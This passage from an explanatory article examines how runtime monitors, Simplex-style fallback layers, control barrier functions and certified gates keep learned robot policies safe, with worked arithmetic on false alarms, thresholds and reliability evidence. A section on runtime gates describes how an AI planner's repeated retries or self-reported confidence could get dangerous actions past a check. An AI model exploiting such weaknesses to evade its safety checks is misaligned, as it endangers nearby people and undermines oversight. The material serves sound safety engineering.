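A robot can stop, sit down or pull over only if something triggers the response. No sensor can detect unfamiliarity the way a light beam detects a leg. The cleaning robot in Shanghai probably left the shop because nothing triggered a fallback, the action a robot takes when its normal plan is no longer reliable. Engineers therefore add runtime monitors, programs that check a robot while it works and raise an alarm when it appears to be failing.

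### Why a learned policy gives no warning

A learned policy produces movements for any camera image of the right size. If engineers have trained an arm to pick up mugs and a cat lies down on the table, the policy still outputs movements in the same format and at the same rate. Training pushes its outputs towards what human demonstrators did in the recorded situations but does not constrain them in other situations, so the policy may leave the cat alone or grasp it firmly.

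The cat is out-of-distribution, which means it is unlike anything in the training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use road signs to show several ways this can happen. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions for which engineers designed a European car, and keeping the car in Europe avoids this problem. Even in Europe, the car may encounter a rare sign that is within those conditions but appears in too few training images for the car to learn it. The car may also fail to learn a sign because of the settings that engineers chose for training.

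An unfamiliar situation does not always lead to failure, and robots also fail in familiar ones. Some monitors measure how unfamiliar the situation is, while others detect signs that the robot is failing.

### What a monitor can measure

One kind of monitor measures how much the current situation differs from past ones. It converts each camera image into a list of numbers and compares that list with the lists from successful runs. If the boxes in those runs averaged 30 centimetres wide, with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, a 36-centimetre box is three standard deviations from the average and might set off an alarm.

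A robot may handle an unfamiliar object well, so a distance monitor can raise a false alarm. Christopher Agia's dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes tests in which two simulated robots tried to close boxes of unfamiliar sizes. They succeeded 41% of the time, but all three distance monitors raised an alarm in every successful run. Such monitors can also miss failures in ordinary-looking scenes. With boxes of familiar sizes, one of the three caught only a quarter of the failures.

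Engineers can instead train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. The networks usually agree in familiar situations, but nothing in their training makes them agree in unfamiliar ones. Running five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one, which is why Agia avoided this method. The networks can also all make the same mistake. If the training data contained no glass doors, all five may treat a glass door as open space. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn of such common failures in systems whose parts share data in *Towards Safe World Models*.

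A third kind of monitor checks whether a robot's successive plans are consistent. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) also checks the plans for very small movements, which suggest that the robot is stuck, and for large, erratic ones. These monitors miss failures in which the robot smoothly carries out the wrong plan.

Finally, a monitor can check whether the robot is making progress. The simplest version is a timer. If a robot usually closes a box in 20 seconds and has not finished after 40, it probably needs help. But a timer reacts slowly, and it can't detect mistakes that don't delay the robot, such as crushing the box.

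### How Sentinel compares plans

Sentinel, which Agia developed with colleagues at Stanford, checks both consistency and progress. It works with policies that plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. In most tests, each plan contained 16 movements and the robot carried out four before replanning. The last 12 movements of the old plan therefore covered the same moments as the first 12 of the new one. If nothing unexpected has happened, these two sets of movements should be similar.

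Comparing just two plans can mislead, because there may be several good ways to do a task. Sentinel therefore draws many plans from the policy each time, 32 or 256 depending on the task, and compares the two groups. One of its measures is:

distance = A + B − 2C

A is the average similarity among the old plans, B among the new plans, and C between the old and new plans. Similarity ranges from close to 0 for very different plans to 1 for identical ones.

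Suppose a robot can pass a vase on the left or the right. If the old and new plans are both split evenly between left and right, A, B and C are all about 0.5 and the distance is 0. If all the old plans go left and all the new ones go right, A and B are 1, C is 0 and the distance is 2. Sentinel adds up these distances during the run, so it can detect constant small changes as well as a sudden reversal.

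With the unfamiliar boxes, this method, which compares groups of plans, raised false alarms in 7% of successful runs. A simpler monitor, which compared the robot's last plan with the most similar new one, raised them in 73%.

### Setting the alarm threshold

The researchers recorded successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and 10 for a real one, and noted the total distance at the end of each. They set the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of these totals. The total never falls during a run, so a run that crosses the threshold also ends above it.

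If a new successful run takes place under the same conditions as the 50 recorded ones, its total is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. If the threshold is the second-highest recorded total, the new run crosses it only by ranking first or second, which has a probability of 2/51, or about 4%.

Setting the threshold at the highest total from 10 recorded runs guarantees only a false-alarm rate of at most 1/11, or about 9%. Guaranteeing at most 5% takes at least 19 runs, and guaranteeing at most 0.1% takes at least 999. These guarantees are averages over many possible sets of recordings. With thresholds chosen for the 5% guarantee, about 28% of sets of 50 runs would still give a true false-alarm rate above 5%.

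The researchers also removed recorded runs in which the robot succeeded but moved jerkily, because Sentinel would otherwise have treated jerky movement as normal. They tried setting the threshold from the demonstrations used to train the policy instead, but this caused many more false alarms.

The guarantee does not cover missed failures. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures, and researchers would need recordings of failures to limit the number missed. The guarantee also does not hold when conditions change. *SAFECAST* (2026) tries to make thresholds more robust to these changes by choosing different runs for training the monitor and setting its threshold.

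### What the vision-language model adds

In one simulated task, two robots had to cover an object with a cloth. When the object was in an unfamiliar place, they often let go of the cloth too early. Their plans were consistent but wrong, and comparing plans caught only 12% of the failures.

Sentinel therefore also sends video of the run to a vision-language model, an AI model that can answer questions about images. The prompt describes the task, the time limit and the time elapsed. The model writes its own questions about what the robot has done, answers them and classifies the run as "ok" or "failure". Sentinel raises an alarm if either the model or the plan comparison detects a failure.

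The model needs video because a single image does not show what has changed. When the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4o only the latest image, it classified every successful box-closing run as a failure. With video, it misclassified 9% of them. For the cloth task, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Taking a majority vote over three different prompts cut its false alarms from 16% to 7%.

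The table shows the results for Sentinel as a whole. The box-closing task appears twice because the researchers tested erratic failures and lack of progress separately.

| Task | Robot | Failures caught by comparing plans | Failures caught by Sentinel | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box, erratic failures | Two simulated mobile arms | 99% | 100% | 13% |
| Closing a box, lack of progress | Two simulated mobile arms | 65% | 96% | 14% |
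| Covering an object | Two simulated mobile arms | 12% | 88% | 11% |
| Pushing a chair under a table | One real mobile arm | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Agia reports an overall detection rate of more than 97%. The real-world result is encouraging, but the test included only ten failures, and a monitor that catches just 75% of failures would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten. The vision-language models date from 2024, and current ones would probably judge the videos better. Agia acknowledges that some failures may fit neither of Sentinel's two categories.

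### Newer monitors

*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses less computation by comparing each plan with the next one instead of generating extra plans to compare. It also measures the size of the movements. A small network trained on successful and failed runs combines the two measurements. In simulation, given the first quarter of one failed run and one successful run, the monitor distinguished the two correctly about 76% of the time.

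The researchers then used the monitor, without retraining it, on a real Unitree humanoid picking up a pear or a milk carton. It classified 11 of 24 runs correctly, while a simplified version of Sentinel's plan comparison classified only one correctly. Random guessing would get about 12 right, so neither monitor was useful on this robot. The score of one suggests that the plan comparison's threshold was badly wrong for the real robot. Engineers might be able to correct the threshold with some recorded runs.

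Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, built a monitor that reads the policy's internal calculations. They trained it on the part of each failed run that came before the failure. They then measured what share of failures each of several monitors caught no later than the moment of failure, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect monitor would score 100, and one that raised alarms at random at the start of runs would score 20. These are the results from one set of simulated tests:

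| Monitor | Familiar tasks | Tasks needing a new skill |
|---|---|---|
| Podolinsky and colleagues' monitor | 68 | 39 |
| Distance from past runs | 71 | 16 |
| Sentinel's plan comparison | 25 | 22 |

The distance monitor was the best of the three on familiar tasks but worse than random alarms on new ones. The test is a little unfair to Sentinel because it leaves out the vision-language model and rewards early warnings. Agia designed Sentinel to detect failures as they happen. On a real robot arm, the new monitor scored 48 on familiar tasks but only 26 on new ones, which was not much better than random alarms.

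Podolinsky and colleagues also set limits on both false alarms and missed failures. If the recorded runs cannot support both limits, their method sets no threshold. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the limits. Engineers can therefore learn that the runs are inadequate before they deploy the robot. When the method did set a threshold, both limits held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the limit on false alarms held in only 40–86% of experiments.

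### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a robot fails in 1 run in 1,000, and its monitor catches 97% of failures but raises a false alarm in 5% of good runs. In 1,000 runs, it will raise about one real alarm and 50 false ones, so about 50 of every 51 alarms will be false. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = p × D / (p × D + (1 − p) × F)

Here p is the share of runs that fail, D is the share of failures the monitor catches, and F is the share of successful runs in which it raises a false alarm.

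Monitors can look better than this in research papers because the tests include many failures. Half the runs in Sentinel's chair test were failures, so 10 of its 11 alarms were real. If only 1 run in 1,000 failed, the same monitor would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 58–71% of their monitor's alarms would be real, but about 58% of all the simulated runs in those tests failed.

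False alarms also take up helpers' time. In the earlier example, one person could look after up to 200 robots that did 60 tasks an hour with 99.9% success. With this monitor, each robot would raise about three alarms an hour. If each alarm took a minute to check, one person could look after only about 20 robots.

If a minute of the robot's time and a minute of the helper's time together cost about 87 cents, the owner pays about $45 for each failure caught. That is worth paying to keep someone from being scalded, but not to save a $20 vase.

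A helper with 20 robots would get an alarm about once a minute, but only about one every 50 minutes would be real. Most people would soon start dismissing alarms after a quick glance. If the helper wrongly dismissed one real alarm in five, the effective detection rate would fall from 97% to 78%.

Half the alarms would be real only if the false-alarm rate were about 0.1%, and a threshold that strict would miss more failures. A second, slower check may work better. If it rejected 90% of the false alarms and confirmed 95% of the real ones, about one in six of the remaining alarms would be real. The second check would have to measure something different from the first monitor, because a copy would repeat the same mistakes.

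False alarms also make up a smaller share of all alarms when failures become more common. If a robot moved to a new building and began failing in one run in ten, about 68% of the monitor's alarms would be real. Several alarms in a row are therefore worth taking seriously. If false alarms are independent, the chance that three good runs in a row would all set off the alarm is 1 in 8,000.

### Enough time to act

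An alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond before harm occurs. A one-second warning is enough for a robot arm to brake before it hits a glass. It is not enough for a humanoid that needs two seconds to sit down, or for a remote helper who needs 30 seconds to look at the scene.

In unfamiliar set-ups, Sentinel raised its alarms an average of 14 seconds into 24-second box-closing runs that failed erratically, and 9 seconds into 13-second cloth runs. The researchers did not record when each failure began, so these averages do not show how much time was left. They also tested the monitors on recorded runs, and the times do not appear to include the wait for the vision-language model, GPT-4o, which took an average of 14 seconds to answer. A robot moving at a quarter of a metre per second would travel 3.5 metres in that time.

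This delay is less serious because the vision-language model mainly detects robots that are stuck or drifting off task. The plan comparison is much faster, so it handles the erratic failures that could quickly do damage. But this arrangement would fail if a robot smoothly poured boiling water beside a cup, because only the slow vision-language model is likely to detect that mistake.

Ma and colleagues point out that monitors based on camera images usually detect an error only after the robot has made it. A monitor that uses the robot's plans or internal calculations can raise an alarm before the robot moves. But many such monitors are trained on runs labelled only as successes or failures. They learn to treat the normal beginning of a failed run as a sign of failure, and may raise the alarm too early or too late.

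Podolinsky and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling the moment of each failure, but they count an alarm raised at that moment as in time. For a humanoid that takes two seconds to sit down, a better test would count only alarms raised at least two seconds before the failure. Every monitor would probably do worse on this test, because there is less evidence of trouble that early. A robot can gain some time by slowing down when its monitor's score starts to rise.

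### Situations nobody imagined

Sceptics object that researchers cannot validate a monitor against situations that nobody has imagined. In Sentinel's tests, the researchers chose the unfamiliar conditions, such as a larger box or an object in a different place. A 97% detection rate on those changes does not show how Sentinel would handle smoke, a power cut or a child's toy on the floor.

Methods that step in when a robot is uncertain are immature, according to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026). The paper distinguishes between formal guarantees, statistical evidence and results that researchers have only observed in tests. By this standard, Sentinel's plan comparison has statistical evidence for its false-alarm rate in familiar conditions. Its ability to catch failures in unfamiliar conditions matters more for safety, but is supported only by test results.

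Defenders reply that a monitor needs to detect only that one of its assumptions has failed, not why. Hodge and colleagues similarly describe monitoring as a way to check that the assumptions engineers made during design still hold. Sentinel's plan comparison assumes that a robot's successive plans will agree when all is well. A slippery floor or a gust of wind could make them disagree, even if nobody had anticipated either.

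This is a good reply, but it works only if the surprise affects something the monitor measures. The Waymo cars that drove past school buses may have had consistent plans, and they were making progress along their routes. To catch that mistake, a monitor would need to check an assumption about school buses, and someone would have to think of that assumption first. More monitors cover more assumptions but also cause more false alarms. Three independent monitors that each raise false alarms in 5% of good runs would together raise them in about 14%.

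Companies can still test how well a monitor handles situations its designers did not expect. One team could build the monitor while another invented strange situations and kept them secret until the test. The test would not cover situations that neither team imagined. Once the robots were in use, the company could also record every failure the monitor missed and publish the total alongside the number of false alarms.

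## Whether AI should have a part in the safety system

A monitor can raise an alarm, but something must then choose the robot's response. Engineers disagree about whether AI should have any part in that choice.

In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026), a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin School, argues for separating safety from the AI's decisions. He reasons that no factory test can predict what a model trained on the internet will do with an unfamiliar object in a kitchen or a hospital room. He wants zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake that works when the AI fails. A simple layer, which engineers verify separately, would have final control over every movement.

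Nvidia, which sells computers and software for robot safety under the name Halos, writes that "AI-driven safety is the key" once robots leave structured spaces. Its main example is a driverless forklift loading a lorry trailer. The forklift's own safety sensors can mistake the cargo and the trailer walls for obstacles. A simple safety system that cannot tell a wall from a worker has to treat the wall as a worker, so the forklift slows to a crawl or stops.

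### Taking over in time

The best-known design for a simple layer is the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it to test new controllers safely and update them while a system was running. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller that may do little more than halt the machine, and a monitor that switches between them. In a modern robot, the learned policy is the high-performance controller.

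*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the safe controller only has to keep the robot safe or make it safe again, not do the robot's job, so it can be simple enough to verify. Deciding when to switch to it is harder, because the monitor must act while the safe controller can still make the robot safe. One method is reachability analysis, which calculates where the robot could end up in the next few moments.

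A robot driving at 2 metres per second towards a line it must not cross needs 1 metre to stop if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared. But the monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds, and the policy might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared between checks. The robot would then cover 0.21 metres, reach 2.2 metres per second and need another 1.21 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to take over if the robot is less than 1.42 metres from the line.

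This works only if the braking figure is right. On a wet floor that halved the braking, the robot would need 2 metres to stop and would cross the line at about 1.1 metres per second. Engineers could always assume a wet floor, but the monitor would then interrupt the policy 2.63 metres from the line even when the floor was dry.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to reduce how often a safety monitor interrupts a robot. A safe controller has a region of attraction, the set of states from which it can bring the robot back to safety. If engineers can certify only a small region, the monitor has to interrupt often. The method uses several safe controllers and calculates the region for the current conditions while the robot runs. In path-following tests, the system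 stayed safe despite injected faults and protected a robot whose policy had learned by copying demonstrations.

The set of states from which a walking robot can stop safely changes with every step. Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate when their humanoid could stop safely, so even a Simplex design may have a learned component in its safety layer.

### Changing a command as little as possible

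A control barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently. Engineers choose a function h that is zero or positive when the robot is safe and negative when it is not. The states in which h is at least zero form the safe set. A filter then lets through only commands that satisfy this condition:

dh/dt ≥ −α × h

Here dh/dt is how fast h would change under the command, and α is a positive constant that engineers choose. The condition allows h to fall quickly well inside the safe set, only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge. If the policy's command breaks the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that meets the condition.

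For the robot approaching the line, h can be the distance that would be left over after full braking:

h = s − v²/(2b)

The distance to the line is s, the speed is v and the hardest possible braking is b. If the robot accelerates at a, the distance s shrinks at a rate of v, while the braking distance grows at a rate of v × a/b. Putting these into the condition and rearranging gives:

a ≤ b × (α × h/v − 1)

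The table shows four separate moments when the robot is moving at 2 metres per second and the policy outputs an acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared. In all four, b is 2 metres per second squared and α is 1 per second.

| Distance to the line | Spare distance h | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) | Command the filter sends (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 | 0 |
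| 2 m | 1 m | −1 | −1 |
| 1 m | 0 m | −2 | −2 |

At 5 metres the filter changes nothing. At 3 metres the robot may keep its speed but not increase it, and at 1 metre it must brake as hard as it can. If the policy had commanded braking at 1.5 metres per second squared when the robot was at 2 metres, the filter would not have changed that command.

The policy can therefore keep working near the edge of the safe region, where Simplex would take over completely. But Jäger and colleagues point out that such filters must solve an optimisation problem as the robot moves and can cause chattering, in which the command switches rapidly back and forth. Chattering is a particular nuisance for a robot carrying something it might spill.

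### Replacing the AI without repeating the safety case

A simple safety layer is attractive partly because a company could retrain its AI every week without repeating the safety argument. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, work out when this is true. They study a gate, a program that checks each action the AI proposes and switches to a certified fallback if it rejects one.

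The AI must have no route to the motors except through the gate. The gate must also certify a whole set of actions as safe, rather than run a separate statistical test on each proposal. Many AI planners try again after a rejection, even without malicious intent, and each retry is another chance for the test to accept a dangerous action. If the test wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous actions, its errors are independent, and every proposal is dangerous, the gate has a 40% chance of accepting one within 10 tries and a 92% chance within 50.

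The gate also cannot rely on what the AI reports about itself. Letting the AI narrow the set of permitted actions is harmless, but a rule that skipped the check whenever the AI reported high confidence would let its actions through even when it was wrong.

If the gate applies a fixed rule and meets these conditions, the risk is at most the probability that the robot's estimate of its situation is ever wrong plus the probability that the engineers' proof fails to hold. This limit does not depend on the AI. A bad AI makes the robot fall back more often, which wastes the owner's time but does not make the robot less safe. The weak point is now the estimate, because the gate still relies on it to locate people.

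### What a simple layer cannot distinguish

Wan and colleagues also prove a result that helps Nvidia's side. If two situations look similar to the gate but call for different decisions, then:

A + B + D ≥ 1

A is the probability that the gate allows an action when it is dangerous, and B is the probability that it blocks the same action when it is harmless. D measures how well the gate's information separates the two situations, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if the gate can always tell them apart.

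If a distance sensor gives the same readings for a trailer wall and a worker's back, then D, which measures how well the readings distinguish the two, is 0. A gate that allows the forklift only 1% of approaches to a worker must then also block at least 99% of its approaches to the wall. If better sensors raised D to 0.95, the gate could keep the same 1% limit and needlessly block only 4% of approaches to the wall. A different decision rule cannot reduce these minimums without more information.

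To avoid this problem, the gate can allow only actions that are safe in both situations, or designers can rule out the dangerous situation in advance. For example, if a fence keeps people out of the loading area, anything near the forklift must be cargo. Simple layers therefore suit places whose owners control what the robot encounters.

Barez wants robots in homes and hospitals, where keeping AI out of the safety system is much harder. He gives the example of a robot arm pouring from a kettle. The arm makes the same movement whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so a safety layer that checks only the movement cannot prevent the scald. Even his zones around people require the robot to find the people first.

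### A robot with a hot drink

The right fallback also depends on what the robot is doing. A robot carrying an empty mug at 1 metre per second can brake at 5 metres per second squared and stop within 10 centimetres. If the mug is full of hot tea, braking that hard may spill the tea and scald the person the stop was meant to protect.

By a rough calculation, if the mug is 8 centimetres wide and the tea is 1.5 centimetres below the rim, steady braking spills the tea at about 3.7 metres per second squared. Braking suddenly makes the tea swing about twice as high, which lowers the limit to nearer 1.8. At that rate the robot needs 28 centimetres to stop. Cutting the power could be worse if the gripper needs power to hold the mug. If the robot is pouring from a kettle, locking its joints leaves the kettle tilted and the water running, so the robot should tip the kettle upright before it stops.

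A simple layer can handle the mug if engineers have anticipated it. They could limit the robot to 0.6 metres per second whenever it holds an open container, so that gentle braking would again take only 10 centimetres. This is safe whether the mug is full or empty, so the layer does not have to detect which, but the robot also carries empty mugs slowly. The rule does not cover a lit candle, however, and engineers cannot write a rule for everything a household might ask a robot to carry.

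### Preparing an escape before the alarm

Large AI models have some knowledge of most household objects, including candles and kettles, but they can take seconds to answer. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, avoid this delay by asking the models before anything goes wrong. Their system, FORTRESS, relies on a separate monitor to raise the alarm. The table shows how long each step took on average with a real drone.

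| Step | When | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Find possible refuges | Before the alarm | 5.8 seconds |
| List possible dangers | Before the alarm | 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, depending on the model |
| Set thresholds for recognising the dangers | Before the alarm | 3.9 or 5.4 seconds, depending on the model |
| Compare the surroundings with the dangers | After the alarm | 0.01 seconds |
| Plan a path to a refuge | After the alarm | 1.3 seconds |

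Engineers describe a refuge in general terms, such as an empty flat roof. Molmo, a vision-language model, marks suitable points in the camera image, and a depth measurement turns them into positions. A second model, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1, lists dangers such as being near a person or a source of heat.

An embedding model then turns each danger into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same for descriptions of scenes the robot has handled safely. FORTRESS treats a new scene as unsafe if it is closer to one of the dangers than the safe scenes usually are. It can therefore accept a ladder but avoid a ladder with a person on it, without needing any record of an accident.

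After the alarm, object detectors identify what is nearby, and a planner looks for a path around the unsafe areas to a refuge. If it finds none, it tries another refuge. A drone flying at 5 metres per second would cover more than 6 metres in the average time it takes to plan, so it would need to slow down or hover while the planner runs.

The researchers first tested how well FORTRESS recognised danger, averaging its accuracy on dangerous and on safe scenes. With the best embedding model for each test, it scored 97% on written descriptions of scenes around boats and 90% on those around cars. When the researchers instead asked OpenAI models directly about each scene, the best scored 83% for boats and 86% for cars. On data from a real four-legged ANYmal robot in a room under construction, FORTRESS scored 90%, 73% or 66%, depending on the embedding model. OpenAI's o3-mini, asked directly, scored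 87% but took about 3 seconds.

These averages don't separate missed dangers from false alarms, a distinction that matters for safety. In the construction room, the best version of FORTRESS caught 82% of the dangerous scenes and wrongly rejected only 2% of the safe ones. OpenAI's o4-mini scored lower overall, but it caught all the dangerous scenes and wrongly rejected 30% of the safe ones.

In simulation, a drone had to land on a city roof while avoiding people, fire engines and other hazards. FORTRESS produced safe plans more than 90% of the time and did better than two earlier methods, AESOP and Safe-Lang, which the researchers had adapted for the task. AESOP avoided collisions but ignored what the objects were, and planned paths close to a fire engine and a rooftop party. Safe-Lang kept 4 metres from every object it detected and often found no path, much like Nvidia's forklift in the trailer.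 FORTRESS failed to find a path only when hazards occupied every roof.

The researchers also flew a real drone with FORTRESS, tracking its position with a motion-capture system. The test is good evidence that the method is fast enough, but weaker evidence of how often it would choose a safe refuge in a real city.

### Detecting people with AI

Agility plans to put AI inside the safety function of Digit 5. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interview about humanoids in factories, the speaker explains that a robot coming down an aisle must recognise a person as a person, "not a stone pillar", before it can respond appropriately.

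According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, an Italian news report, Digit 5 will move aside or stand still for someone at a distance, and crouch into a sitting position if they come very close. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, says the response depends on the exact kind of human presence the robot detects. The robot uses several types of vision-based sensor, and its detection software runs on Nvidia's IGX Thor computer.

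According to techAU, a separate safety controller triggers the response. The controller cannot react to a person the AI does not detect, so the detection needs certification too. Nvidia (2026) says its inspection lab will help check Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity against existing standards before an outside body makes the final decision. Nvidia supplies the computer that its lab will be inspecting, so the outside body's certificate will be much stronger evidence than the lab's findings. Velagapudi said Agility was still building its safety case.

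The existing standards give limited help with learned components. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), also known as TR 5469, offers guidance on them. A new technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will add requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the German standards body, lists three uses of AI that the requirements cover:

- AI inside a safety function, as Agility plans for Digit
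- AI that a conventional safety function guards, as Barez recommends
- AI that helps engineers design and check safety functions.

The specification therefore does not settle the argument between Barez and Nvidia. It calls for suitable methods and designs in each case, and companies must use it together with the ordinary functional safety standards. According to BSI, it covers all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning, as well as how security threats could affect safety. ISO/IEC lists the part containing worked examples as still a committee draft when a vote on it closed in April 2026.

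Nvidia says it leads the work on the specification, and Agility Robotics contributes to it. Agility wants the specification to address two principles: makers should measure how well their AI performs, including how well they can detect its failures, and they should keep monitoring it after deployment in case its performance drifts or conditions change.

### How often would the AI miss someone?

Whether AI should have a part in the safety system depends mainly on engineers being able to show that a learned component fails rarely enough for a safety function. Performance level d allows no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If a robot met people ten times an hour and nothing else protected them, its detector could miss no more than one person in 10 million encounters.

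People who distrust AI in this role can point out that its errors differ from the random failures of a relay. Engineers can estimate how often a relay fails by running thousands of identical ones. The failure rate of an AI system that detects people depends on who walks past, what they are wearing and how they are standing, so it may change when the robot moves to a new building. A software update may also change it.

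Checking more images may not help either, because a detector's errors are often not independent. If it fails to recognise someone kneeling under a dark coat in one image, it may miss them in every image.

Agility and Nvidia can reply that simple sensors have blind spots too. A laser scanner at ankle height will not detect a worker leaning in from above, however reliable its electronics are. Makers can also narrow the problem by starting in warehouses, where the floors are flat and the people are trained adults. And an AI that missed one person in 10,000 would meet the target of one miss in 10 million if it were paired with an independent scanner that missed one in 1,000.

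This reply is a good argument for using AI alongside another sensor, but not for relying on it alone. An AI detector that misses one time in 10,000 can be useful as an additional way to trigger a stop. If it were the only protection, it would miss someone about every 1,000 hours, a thousand times more often than level d allows.

### Combining AI with a simple layer

Nvidia's design for the forklift already combines AI with a simple program that follows fixed rules. Cameras on the building cover the loading area, and AI tracks the people and vehicles in it. A monitor checks whether a camera has failed or the scene has become too unlike the training data, for example because the lights have dimmed. Another program discards messages that arrive late. The simple program, which has a fixed set of states, makes the final decision and runs on an isolated part of the computer with its own power and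 clock.

When the forklift is inside the trailer and the loading area is empty, this program mutes the forklift's own safety sensors so it can work at full speed. The program switches them back on if someone enters the area or a camera becomes unreliable. The certification company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept. Nvidia says this approach helps reduce safety incidents and needless stops.

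The weakness is that the AI's report can remove a protection. If workers entered the loading area five times a day during muting and the cameras missed one entry in 10,000, the sensors would wrongly stay off about once every five and a half years at one loading bay. Across 100 bays, this would happen about every 20 days. Isolating the final program does not prevent this, because the program would be correctly applying its rules to a wrong report.

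Wan and colleagues' reasoning implies that the AI should be free to add restrictions but should need evidence certified by engineers to lift one. In the loading area, a gate with a safety switch could confirm that nobody had entered since the last check. The gate would be the kind of barrier the cameras were supposed to replace, but it may cost less than running the forklift slowly.

Digit 5 will also have outside help. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot immediately, and on systems that extend the robot's awareness beyond its own sensors. The pendant does not depend on the AI but, like any emergency stop, it works only if someone notices the danger in time.

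AI can also choose a fallback while a simple layer limits the consequences of a bad choice. With the hot drink, the AI might propose putting the mug on the nearest table. The simple layer would limit the robot to 0.6 metres per second, keep it away from anything its scanner detected and allow it perhaps 5 seconds to finish. If the mug was not on the table by then, the robot would brake gently and keep the mug upright.

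FORTRESS would need a similar deadline. If its planning times follow a bell curve, about one plan in ten would take longer than 2 seconds. A drone could hover until the plan was ready if it had enough battery and the air around it was clear.

### When both layers use the same sensor

Two layers give little extra protection if both rely on the same wrong reading. A robot might drive at 2 metres per second towards a glass door with a wall 2 metres behind it. When the robot is 1 metre from the door, a camera and a laser scanner that both see through the glass measure the nearest obstacle as 3 metres away. The policy keeps driving, and the barrier function calculates 2 metres of spare distance and allows the robot to keep its speed. A Simplex monitor would not take over until the reading fell to 1.42 metres, after the robot had hit the door.

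Every calculation in this example is correct. Wan and colleagues note that the classic versions of both methods assume the robot knows its state exactly. A proof based on that assumption does not cover cases where the distance is wrong.

Even a small overlap in the failures of two sensors matters, as it does for the two channels of an emergency stop. If each sensor misses one person in 1,000, and dust or steam hides 5% of those people from the other sensor too, both miss the same person 50 times as often as they would if they failed independently.

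Engineers can reduce the overlap by choosing sensors that work on different physical principles. Ultrasound reflects off glass, for example, and a bumper detects anything it touches. Mounting the sensors separately also helps, because a knock to a shared mast can misalign everything on it. Dirt on the robot's lenses doesn't affect cameras mounted on the building, but a power cut that darkens the building affects both sets of cameras.

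The simple layer can also check readings against the robot's movement. If the wheels have carried the robot 20 centimetres towards a stationary obstacle and the measured distance has not changed, the sensor may have frozen. When two sensors give different distances, the layer can act on the shorter one, though this causes some needless stops. These checks don't help if both sensors give the same plausible but wrong reading.

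Limiting the robot's strength, weight and speed helps regardless of what its sensors miss. But a light, weak robot cannot lift the 23 kg loads that Agility expects Digit 5 to carry.

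## How much evidence shows that a robot is reliable enough

Digit 5 will be heavy and strong enough to injure people, so Agility will have to show that it rarely does. The most obvious evidence, a long record without accidents, is weaker than it seems.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot seriously injures people at a constant average rate of r per hour, and each injury is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no injuries in n hours is e^(−rn). This chance falls as r rises, and it reaches 5% when:

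e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if an event does not occur in n hours, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the true rate were above this limit, there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures. This is different from a 95% chance that the robot is safe, which also depends on what engineers knew about the robot before the test.

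Digit robots have worked about 65,000 hours for customers. If none of them seriously injured anyone, the upper limit on the rate of serious injury is about one in 22,000 hours, or 11 years of full-time work for one person. The 800 robots that Agility envisages for 2027 would work about 3.2 million hours a year on two shifts. At that rate, they would seriously injure about 145 people a year. The true rate may be far lower, but 65,000 hours are too few to show it.

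Showing that the injury rate is below one per million hours takes 3 million hours without an injury. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 5,000 hours a year, would reach that total in about seven months. The five or six robots that could have produced Digit's record would need about 140 years. A single injury would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

### Injuries and failed stops

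Performance level d also has a limit of one per million hours, but it applies to dangerous failures of a safety function, not to injuries. The number of injuries those failures cause depends on how often someone needs the robot to stop.

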